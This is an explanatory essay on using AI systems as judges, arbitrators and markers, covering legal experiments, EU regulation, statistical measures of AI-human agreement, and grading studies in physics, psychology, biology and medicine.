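In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with 31 US federal judges on the same simulated appeal. The judges had decided the appeal in an earlier study by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, and it was based on a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. GPT-4o received nearly the same materials as the judges, including the facts, the lawyers' arguments, and summaries of the statute and the lower court's decision.

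The appeal had four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. A judge who strictly applied the law would respond to the precedent and ignore how sympathetic the defendant was.

GPT-4o followed precedent and was not influenced by sympathy, as was true of law students in the earlier research. The professional judges, however, were influenced by sympathy and little affected by precedent. Posner and Saran (2025) then tried to make the model behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude wrote and they edited, reports that they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, separately, told it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

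The result could mean that the judges were biased or that they were wise. Posner and Saran lean towards the second explanation. They argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome, and that GPT-4o must be the worse judge because it decided like a student. The second argument is weak, because experienced judges are better than students at many things, such as running a trial, but not necessarily in every way they differ. Sympathy can also lead a judge to favour a likeable defendant over an equally deserving one.

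The sample was also small. With 31 judges and four versions, each version had only about eight judges, too few to measure the effects of sympathy and precedent precisely.

Norton describes another way to handle a bad rule. When the law compels a result that will set a bad precedent, Norton follows it but may add a footnote explaining the problem or urge the higher court to reconsider. An AI judge could likewise apply the rule and flag cases where the outcome seems unjust. Someone with the authority to change the rule would then have to review those cases.

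Posner's lecture also covered a later experiment on *choice of law*, the question of which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. The human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes. This suggests that AI judges may already do better than human judges in cases that only require applying a clear rule. For close cases, Posner still wanted a human "to flip the coin so we can argue about it", a preference that has little to do with accuracy, since a human would be no more accurate than an AI when choosing by chance.

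### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

In arbitration, the two sides in a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it. The American Arbitration Association announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) that an AI system could now take part in arbitrating construction disputes between two parties when all the evidence is in writing. According to the law firm Aceris Law, the system was trained on more than 1,500 arbitrators' decisions from the association's past construction cases.

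The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out four steps:

1. Both sides submit their claims and evidence.
2. The AI summarises each side's case, and the parties check that the summaries are accurate.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award.

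Both parties must agree to use the system. An official at the association told the law firm Akin Gump, in *International Arbitration*, that the human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award".

This design meets much of the demand for reasons and responsibility. The second step may even improve on ordinary practice because, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes, parties often feel that an arbitrator has not understood their case. The parties' consent also gives the process some authority that a court would lack if it imposed an AI judge on people.

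The design does less to preserve skill. The system learned from awards that people wrote unaided, but future awards in these cases will start as AI drafts. If the association later trains a new version on those awards, it will partly be training on the AI's own output. Arbitrators who only revise drafts may also get less practice at working out a decision from the evidence.

### What the law requires

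The EU's AI Act classes many AI systems that mark exams or help courts as *high-risk* rather than banning them. Their developers must meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. The category covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, systems that help a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems used in a similar way in arbitration.

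These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will generally cover systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

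The high-risk category includes systems that only suggest a verdict. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* includes in it a system that proposes grades for work that counts towards a final mark, but exempts a tool that flags inconsistent marking by teachers for a person to investigate. For courts, the Commission treats a system that drafts judgments as high-risk, even for small claims, but exempts one that checks a judge's finished draft for unaddressed factual questions. In both fields, the rules are lighter when a person judges first and the AI checks the result.

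The Act's introductory text goes further for courts. Recital 61, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". The recital on education has no such sentence. Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

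England's exams regulator, Ofqual, stated in its 2024 policy on AI that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with its regulations. Exam boards could still use AI alongside human markers, for example to find marks that need a second look.

### Whether human approval means much

These rules assume that the person involved makes a judgement, but people often approve a machine's verdict without checking it. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn that courts using language models risk relying on them uncritically. Suppose an AI arbitrator gets 5 of 100 draft awards wrong and the human reviewer catches one. The other four go out with the reviewer's signature, which makes them look more trustworthy than they are and leaves the reviewer to take the blame.

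Careful review also reduces the savings that justify using AI. An arbitrator who studies all the evidence afresh saves little time, but one who reads only the draft may not notice that it left out an argument.

European law partly recognises this problem. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself count as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a teacher's signature might not be enough if the teacher always accepted the AI's mark.

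Institutions can test whether their reviewers are paying attention. They can plant errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers catch, or have reviewers record their own verdict before seeing the AI's. Nielsen and colleagues argue that the design of the software also affects how critically judges use a model's output.

Alternatively, the AI could decide first, and everyone could have a right of appeal to a person. If students appealed against the marks on 5% of 10,000 essays, teachers would re-mark 500 and could give each one proper attention. This could meet much of the demand for a person to explain the decision and take responsibility for it, provided the teacher marks the essay afresh and can overrule the AI.

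Appeals would miss many mistakes, though. Students whose marks are too high have no reason to appeal, and some whose marks are too low won't realise it or won't feel confident enough to object. The essays re-marked on appeal would therefore not be a random sample, which would make them a poor calibration set. A school would also need to re-mark some randomly chosen essays.

### If the AI judge were never wrong

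If an AI judge gave the correct verdict in every case that had one, the argument from loss of skill would be much weaker, because people would have no errors to catch. But they would still need independent verdicts to establish that the judge was perfect, and to notice if an update changed that. Some skills would also be worth keeping for other reasons. For example, a teacher who marks essays learns what the class has misunderstood.

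Even if an AI's verdicts were always right, people would still want reasons, though the demand would be weaker. A student who deserved to fail would still want to know what was wrong with the essay, but an AI could explain that, and the student could check the explanation against the essay. Responsibility would matter less because there would be no wrong verdicts to answer for. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025, and few players would want a person to call the lines if the system were perfect. But many people would still object to a machine sending someone to prison, however accurate it was, because they think only a person acting for the community has the right to do so.

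Even if an AI judge were perfectly accurate, the arguments about public decisions and legitimate disagreement would still hold. The judge could correctly report that 60% of people accept a joke and 40% do not, but whether the objections of 40% are enough to remove it is not a question of accuracy.

If people wrote the rules and AI judges applied them, the two jobs would be hard to separate completely, because new cases expose gaps in the rules. For example, if a student ignores the essay question and writes something brilliant, the rubric may not cover it, and whoever marks the essay also decides what the rubric should reward. People who want to keep control of the standard would therefore need to judge some unusual cases themselves.

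## How to measure agreement between AI and human judges

A figure such as "85% agreement", which people often cite to argue that AI judges can already replace human ones, can be strong evidence or almost none. Its strength depends on how often the judges would agree by chance and which items the percentage leaves out.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose a person and an AI judge compare the same 100 pairs of answers, and each prefers answer A in 80 of them. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick A 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would pick B 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They would agree on 68% of the pairs by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining 32 points they achieve:

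κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two agree on 85% of the pairs, kappa is 0.17 / 0.32, or about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70 if each judge uses two labels equally often, and about 0.78 if each uses three equally often.

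RewardBench shows why agreement needs to be corrected for chance. The usual software for this benchmark always puts the better answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. Kappa reveals the problem. With this fixed order, the expected agreement equals the observed agreement, so even an excellent judge gets a kappa of zero. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, their judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

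Kappa also depends on the proportion of good and bad answers. A judge that accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 90% of bad ones agrees with the reference labels 90% of the time, whatever the proportion. Its kappa is 0.80 when half the answers are good, but falls to 0.43 when 95% are good. Its sensitivity and specificity are 90% in both cases, so they describe the judge better than kappa does.

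### Marks and rankings

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. That suits a choice between A and B, but not marks, where giving a 4 instead of a 5 is a smaller mistake than giving a 1. *Quadratic weighted kappa* uses the squared difference between the marks:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance value comes from pairing every mark one marker gave with every mark the other gave. *Rank-order agreement* is how closely two markers agree on the order of the same pieces of work, regardless of the marks they gave. A common measure is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

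Suppose a teacher gives five essays the marks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a six-point scale. Three AI markers then mark the same essays:

| AI marker | Marks | Same mark as teacher | Kappa | Weighted kappa | Rank-order agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 20% | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Lenient | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0% | −0.19 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Cautious | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

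The reversed marker gives the same set of marks as the teacher, so the average and the spread are identical. A school that compared only the distribution of marks would see nothing wrong, although the best essay got the lowest mark. Ordinary kappa is 0 because the two markers agree on one essay in five, the rate expected by chance. Weighted kappa is −1 because the average squared difference between their marks is 8, twice the 4 expected by chance.

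A lenient marker who gives every essay one mark more than the teacher does will never match the teacher's marks, but will rank the essays in the same order. This marker would choose the same prizewinner as the teacher, but would pass students who fell just short of the pass mark unless someone subtracted one mark from each essay.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest systematic evaluation of AI judges so far. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 models from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgements in 118 runs. The models judged 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons that have human votes; 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench. The researchers switched off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so some judges might do better in normal use.

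Six of the judges show the main pattern. The agreement figures leave out ties, and the ranks are by kappa among all 21 judges:

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa (rank) | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 (1) | 96.4% | 0.84 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 (2) | 95.6% | 0.88 (1) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.49 (3) | 79.1% | 0.55 (13) |
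| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 (5) | 66.4% | 0.28 (20) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 (17) | 86.8% | 0.72 (5) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 (18) | 64.5% | 0.29 (19) |

On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B looks nearly as good as Claude Opus 4.6. On JudgeBench, where guessing would score 50%, Llama is right about two-thirds of the time and Claude is right almost always. Llama fell 15 places, the largest drop of any judge, and 11 of the 21 judges moved at least four places between benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

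Some of this movement is noise. The 13 judges ranked 5th to 17th on MT-Bench have kappas between 0.43 and 0.47, and with 2,391 comparisons the sampling error on each is about ±0.03, so small differences in the votes could easily reorder them. Scores on JudgeBench vary much more, from 0.27 to 0.88, so sampling error does not explain Llama's poor result there.

MT-Bench also doesn't show progress between generations of models. OpenAI released GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 between 2024 and 2026. Their kappas are nearly the same on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46) but rise on JudgeBench (0.31, 0.49 and 0.61). Norman and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

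### How ties widen the gap

On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this *kappa deflation* and attribute it to chance agreement. But they also put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one-third, and at that level a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.78, only seven points lower.

Most of the remaining difference comes from ties. The raw percentage leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa includes all three labels (A, B and tie). Because the two figures cover different sets of items, subtracting one from the other does not isolate the effect of chance.

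We can estimate the size of each effect from Claude Opus 4.6's kappa of 0.489. If chance agreement is one-third, the model's agreement on all items must be about 66% (1/3 + 0.489 × 2/3). Including ties therefore lowers its score from 85% to 66%, and correcting for chance lowers it further to 49%, so each step accounts for about half of the gap.

Zheng and colleagues found the same drop for GPT-4 in 2023. On the opening questions, leaving out ties removed 484 of 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4's verdicts and human votes. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the human voters agreed on only about a third of those. An "85% agreement" based on the rest gives little information about how well a judge recognises that two answers are equally good.

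The gap is smaller on the other benchmarks, averaging 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. When two labels are equally common, kappa equals twice the agreement minus 1, so the gap between the two equals the judge's error rate. The judges averaged about 91% on RewardBench, so the correction for chance would explain about nine of the 10 points.

A kappa of 0.49 is close to what people achieve with each other on the same task. With ties included and chance agreement set at one-third, the human voters' agreement with each other corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44 on the opening questions and 0.50 on the follow-ups. The 21 AI judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. These results are consistent with the 2023 finding that AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, though both levels of agreement are modest.

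### Repeatable but biased

Norman and colleagues also had 17 of the judges evaluate the same MT-Bench and JudgeBench items three to five times. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most repeatable on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Both also had strong *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

Researchers measured position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. One position won about 69% of the time with Qwen and about 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two largest biases among the 21 judges. Swapping the answers changed Qwen's verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs.

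A highly repeatable judge can also have little position bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the third most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, and swapping the order of the answers changed only 3.5% of its verdicts there and 2% on JudgeBench. Developers therefore have to measure repeatability and bias separately.

A judge with almost no average position bias can also change many of its verdicts when the answers are swapped. MiniMax M2.7's choices were within two points of an even split between positions, but swapping the answers changed 18% of its verdicts on MT-Bench. The changes in one direction nearly cancelled those in the other. Some may have been random, since MiniMax's verdicts were also the least repeatable of any judge's. Developers should therefore count how many verdicts change, as well as how often each position wins.

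Repeatability was high partly because the researchers set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Earlier studies that they cite, including *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0 but as little as 70% of the time at 1, so a repeatability score applies only to the setting at which it was measured.

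Some "reliability" statistics barely describe the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known. Zhu then calculated KR-20 for the 180 answers with usable verdicts. This statistic, from educational testing, is high when answers that satisfy one point on a checklist tend to satisfy the others.

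A low KR-20 does not necessarily mean that a judge is unreliable, because the score also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. KR-20 was 0.52 both for Claude's verdicts and for the correct verdicts, which contained no errors. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Comparing Claude's verdicts with the correct ones was more useful. Claude accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer had missed and rejected only 0.1% of those the answer had covered. This comparison shows that the judge is too lenient, which KR-20 does not, and a developer could respond by tightening the instructions.

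### The alternative annotator test

No value of kappa automatically justifies replacing a person, because the right standard depends on how well people do the same task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the AI with each human annotator (a person who labels the items). Their test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, and it gives a yes-or-no answer:

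1. **Leave one person out.** Set aside one annotator's labels and use the remaining annotators as the standard.
2. **Compare.** For each item, see whether the AI or the excluded annotator agrees with more of the others. If they do equally well, both get credit.
3. **Allow for cost.** Because AI labels are cheaper, subtract an allowance, ε, from the annotator's share of credited items. A statistical test then checks whether the AI's share is higher than what is left.
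4. **Count wins.** Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three annotators label an item A, A and B, and the AI labels it A. When the annotator who chose B is left out, the AI agrees with both remaining annotators and the omitted annotator agrees with neither, so only the AI gets credit. When an annotator who chose A is left out, that annotator and the AI each agree with one of the remaining two, so both get credit.

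Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) used the test in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, a study of neurons, the small units inside a language model. They wanted an AI judge to do two tasks, choosing which of five descriptions explained why a neuron responded to a piece of text and choosing the better of two descriptions. Three graduate students labelled 50 items for each task, and the researchers set ε to 0.15, a value they considered suitable for skilled annotators.

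| Task | AI's average share of credited items | Annotators' average share | AI's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a description to a text | 0.89 | 0.81 | 2 of 3 |
| Choose the better description | 0.897 | 0.885 | 3 of 3 |

Both judges passed, but the one with the larger average lead beat fewer annotators, because each win depends on a comparison with one annotator on only 50 items.

Without the allowance, the judges would probably have failed, because, judging by the averages, leads of eight points and one point are too small to be statistically significant with 50 items. With an allowance of 0.15, an AI can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. For example, it could do better than an annotator on 10% of items and worse on 20%, and still win with a large enough sample. That may be acceptable in exchange for much cheaper labels, but a pass does not show that the AI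 is as accurate as a person.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets, using four prompting methods. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. This shows that a usable judge often exists, but the more judges a team tries, the more likely one is to pass by luck. The test's built-in correction accounts for comparing a judge with several annotators, but not for choosing among several judges. A team that picks the best of many judges should test that judge again on new items.

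### When different people label different items

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every item. Large projects rarely meet this requirement, since crowd workers may label a few items and leave, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that needs only several labels per item, regardless of who gave them. The earlier method could not have handled 11 of the paper's 20 datasets.

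AltRA-Test checks whether replacing one human label per item with the AI's label makes a panel less consistent. It draws a random sample of items and picks three human labels for each to form one panel, then forms a second panel by replacing one of the three labels with the AI's. It measures agreement within each panel using Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of annotators.

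The test allows the panel that includes the AI up to 10% more disagreement than the all-human panel. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by 0.04, to 0.56. If human agreement is 0.90, it may fall by only 0.01. The test repeats the sampling 300 times, and the AI passes if the drop in agreement stays within this limit in at least 95% of the repetitions.

In simulations with known correct labels, when an AI annotator was more accurate than the human ones, the test accepted it 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. It accepted less accurate AI annotators less than 5% of the time. On a dataset of images with known labels, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations.

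Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings passed (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pairing, 95 passed (47%), though the extra attempts made passing easier. In 49 of the 71 default passes, adding the AI's label raised the panel's agreement, which suggests that the AI agreed with the group more than a typical annotator did. The results depended mainly on the task, so they support replacing human judges for only some tasks.

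These figures are less favourable to AI judges than the earlier study's nine datasets out of ten, even though some of the models are much newer. The main reason is probably that the earlier study counted a dataset if at least one judge succeeded on it, while the later one counted every judge, including small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The datasets and tests also differ.

Passing the test means little if human judges hardly agree with each other. When their labels are nearly random, replacing one with another random label changes nothing, and the margin is also at its widest. In the simulations, an AI that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1 but sometimes passed below that. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Several of their datasets fall below that, including one of preferences between computer-generated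 voices, where agreement was 0.01.

### Noisy and divided human labels

Every measure in this section uses human labels as the standard, so errors in the labels limit how well it can measure a judge's accuracy. Suppose 10% of the human labels on a set of yes-or-no items are wrong. A perfect judge would agree with the labels 90% of the time, while a judge that made the same mistakes as the annotators would agree 100% of the time and look better. Neither kappa nor the two replacement tests can detect mistakes that the annotators and the AI share. Collecting more labels from the same people would not help, because they would repeat the mistakes.

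Some items have no single correct label because people can reasonably interpret the criteria in more than one way. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. For example, a comment may be offensive in one setting and harmless in another. If annotators have to choose "toxic" or "not toxic", the label does not record whether they also found the other answer reasonable.

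Measuring agreement with people who must pick one label, even when they think either is reasonable, can make a better AI judge look worse. Suppose people label 100 comments "toxic" or "not toxic". They think either label is reasonable for 30 of them, but always choose "not toxic" when forced to pick one. AI judge X labels all 30 "toxic" and makes no mistakes on the other 70, so it agrees with people 70% of the time. AI judge Y labels the 30 "not toxic" but gets ten of the clear cases wrong, so it agrees 90% of the time. A developer who chose by agreement would pick Y, although X never gave a label that people considered unreasonable.

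An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), tested how much it could matter that some people would accept more than one answer. It used five language models as judges of public comments labelled for toxicity. The data did not distinguish "not toxic" from "hard to say", and the researchers did not know how many people who gave one of these answers would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several assumptions. If none would have, the usual method of comparing judges with the majority label picked the best judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5. If 30% would have, the method still picked Claude, even though it agreed with people on whether to allow a comment only 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small.

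The reversal depends on an assumed 30%, so it shows that the usual method can fail badly, but not how often it does. Guerdan and colleagues also prove that a single forced choice cannot show which other labels people would have accepted, even if nobody makes a mistake. To find out, developers would have to either let people select every label they find reasonable or add a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use.

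Having more people label each item also helps. In the researchers' simulations, one person's label led to a different decision from the whole population's on 30% of items. Going from one label per item to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. A single label on a question that allowed for "maybe" worked as well as three labels on one that did not, so allowing for "maybe" could cut the labelling by two-thirds.

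When people disagree because they belong to groups with different views, the replacement tests favour an AI that follows the larger group. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different correct answers. An AI that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. They suggest running the test separately within each group if the dataset records each person's group. If it does not, researchers can use a stricter version of the test, which also fails an AI that makes the panel much *more* consistent, because the extra consistency may come from hiding a minority view.

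## Which kinds of work AI judges assess well

Much of the evidence for replacing human judges comes from a few kinds of work, such as chatbot answers and reviews of papers. This evidence supports using AI judges on essays or legal arguments only if success on one kind of work carries over to another. A good way to test this is to change the format of the work while keeping the subject and the judges the same, as Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) did at Durham University in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*.

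### Questions, plots and essays in physics

The Durham team had five leading models from late 2025 mark physics work that people had already marked. Only three of the models accepted images, so the other two did not mark the plots. This is how closely the models' marks followed the human order when they had no model solution or marking guidance:

| Work | Amount | Human markers per item | Rank-order agreement |
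|---|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | 771 | 1 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| School and textbook questions | 1,151 | 3 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Plots from a laboratory course | 1,400 | 3 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Short essays | 275, in 55 scripts | 5 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

People and models scored each plot from 0 to 5 for correctness and clarity. The essays were about 300 words long and covered topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Each script contained five essays by one author, and the correlations compare whole scripts.

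A model's accuracy on one format was a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest average error of the five models on the school and textbook questions (9% of the available marks) and the largest on the essays (25 marks out of 100). Averaging the five models' marks did not help with the essays, where the average correlated with the human mark at 0.09.

The results for questions may be too favourable, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers and students may make mistakes that are harder to judge. The team had no student answers it could use. The essays and plots included work by both students and AI.

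### What a model solution changes

The school and textbook questions have published answers, so the team could also test the judges with a correct solution and with a false one. In both tests, the team told the judges to compare each answer with the solution and mark strictly. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the correct ones, for example by changing a sign or doubling the main number.

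| Condition | Average error of the combined mark | Rank-order agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | 12.7% of available marks | 0.85 |
| Correct solution | 8.3% | 0.89 |
| False solution | 31.6% | 0.77 |

The AI judges' error was about a third lower with a correct solution and more than twice as high with a false one. The judges apparently relied on the solution instead of checking the physics themselves, as the new instructions encouraged them to do. Even with the correct solution, they were less accurate than people, whose average error was 5.1%. That figure slightly understates human error, because each marker's own vote helped decide the correct mark.

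When they weren't shown the correct solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero. One of these answers calculated the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool but left out the pressure of the air above the water, which accounts for most of the force. Showing the models the correct solution reduced the number of such cases to 2, but raised the number of correct answers that all five gave zero from 9 to 12. The models were sometimes too literal, as when all five rejected an answer of 9.361 yards because the textbook gave 9.4.

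### The problem with the essay marks

The five human markers did not agree on the order of the essays. The average correlation between any two of them was 0.054, so the near-zero result for essays does not by itself show that AI judges cannot mark them.

We can estimate how well another person would have done. If any two markers have a correlation of r, a new marker's correlation with the average of k markers should be about

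r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.054 and k = 5, a sixth person's marks would be expected to correlate at 0.11 with the average of the five. The combined AI mark correlated at 0.09, so it ordered the essays about as well as a sixth person probably would have. Even a marker who saw perfectly what the five people's judgements had in common would have reached only about 0.47. These estimates are rough, because with 55 essays the true correlation between two markers could be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.31.

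Giving the AI judges the human markers' guidance did not improve their ranking of the scripts. Adding five example scripts with their marks reduced the average error of the combined mark from 13.4 marks to 3.2, less than half the average gap between two human markers (6.8). But the correlation with the human ranking was still only 0.03.

The examples had mainly taught the judges what marks to expect. The human marks averaged 66 and varied little, so a marker who gave every script 66 without reading it would have been off by only about 2.4 marks. A university that checked only the average error would have thought the examples had solved the problem.

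### Longer essays at three universities

OpRaise, a project led from the University of Cambridge, tested AI judges on real coursework and exams. Its *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, covers 761 psychology essays by 125 students. The team tried 27 prompts per model on 153 of the essays, then used the best prompts to mark the whole set with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. It combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models, and measured accuracy against the official marks.

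| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average gap in marks | Rank-order agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

Degree bands are the five broad grades that UK universities award, from a first to a fail. No second person marked the study's essays independently. OPRAISE describes agreement at Cambridge as close to what two human markers usually achieve, and agreement at the other two as lower.

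The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that the researchers suspect the range of grades explains why AI agreed with human markers more at some universities than at others. Cambridge's range was the narrowest and Manchester Metropolitan's the widest. A narrow range makes the right band easier to guess but usually makes essays harder to rank, and Cambridge had the best agreement on ranking too, so the type of assessment may matter more. All the Cambridge essays came from supervised exams and all the Manchester Metropolitan ones from coursework, while Nottingham had both. Exam essays may show differences in students' knowledge more clearly.

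The AI marks also clustered towards the middle. On average, every model gave several marks fewer than the human marker to an essay the human had marked 75, and several more to one marked 50. A second human marker would probably show some of the same pattern, since the essays with the highest marks include some that the first marker happened to overrate. But a second person's marks would probably be about as spread out as the first's, while the AI marks had between 47% and 82% of the human spread, depending on the model and university.

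AI marks tended to be higher for longer essays and for those with a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences or more connecting words. These effects were small but statistically significant, and the same features had almost no relationship with the human marks. The models also agreed with each other more than with people. Weighted kappa was above 0.74 for every pair of models, compared with 0.33 to 0.61 between the combined AI mark and the human one.

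OPRAISE also ran nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students. Participants struggled to tell AI feedback from human feedback when both were the same length. Even so, some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work, and participants accepted variation between human markers more readily than variation between AI systems. A sample of 25 people is too small to show how common these objections are.

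Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), researchers at Cardiff and Melbourne, found that AI marks also clustered toward the middle of the scale in biology. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, they had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year essays on seven criteria, using four prompting methods. The overall marks were often close to the human ones, but the marks on individual criteria were not. According to Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), the largest gap between average AI and human marks was 16.1, and the largest gap on a single essay was 40.

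These gaps are hard to interpret because only one person had marked each essay, so a gap of 40 could be partly that person's mistake. The researchers also chose the essays to include high and low marks, which makes any second marker more likely to give marks closer to the middle. Both models are weaker than the best current ones. The models in this study usually gave higher marks than people did, while those at Durham gave marks about 14 too low before they saw examples. A university therefore can't assume that an AI marker will be too strict or too generous.

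### Medicine

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, splits the judgement of a reply into separate criteria written by physicians, and an AI grader decides whether the reply meets each one. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes a check of that grader using 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. The grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, and both rates were between 55% and 75%. Physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases.

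*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the English test, reports a slightly less favourable comparison for the English original. It measures agreement with an F1 score that has a maximum of 1 and weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. On 52 shared cases, AI graders scored 0.67 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.73 against each other.

On the Japanese version, the best grader scored 0.85 against the final verdicts, for which a further review had settled the physicians' disagreements. Two physicians scored 0.86 and 0.90 against the same verdicts, although their own votes had helped to decide them. The physicians scored only 0.76 with each other, but this does not show that the grader was better than a physician, because that figure compares them with each other rather than with the final verdicts.

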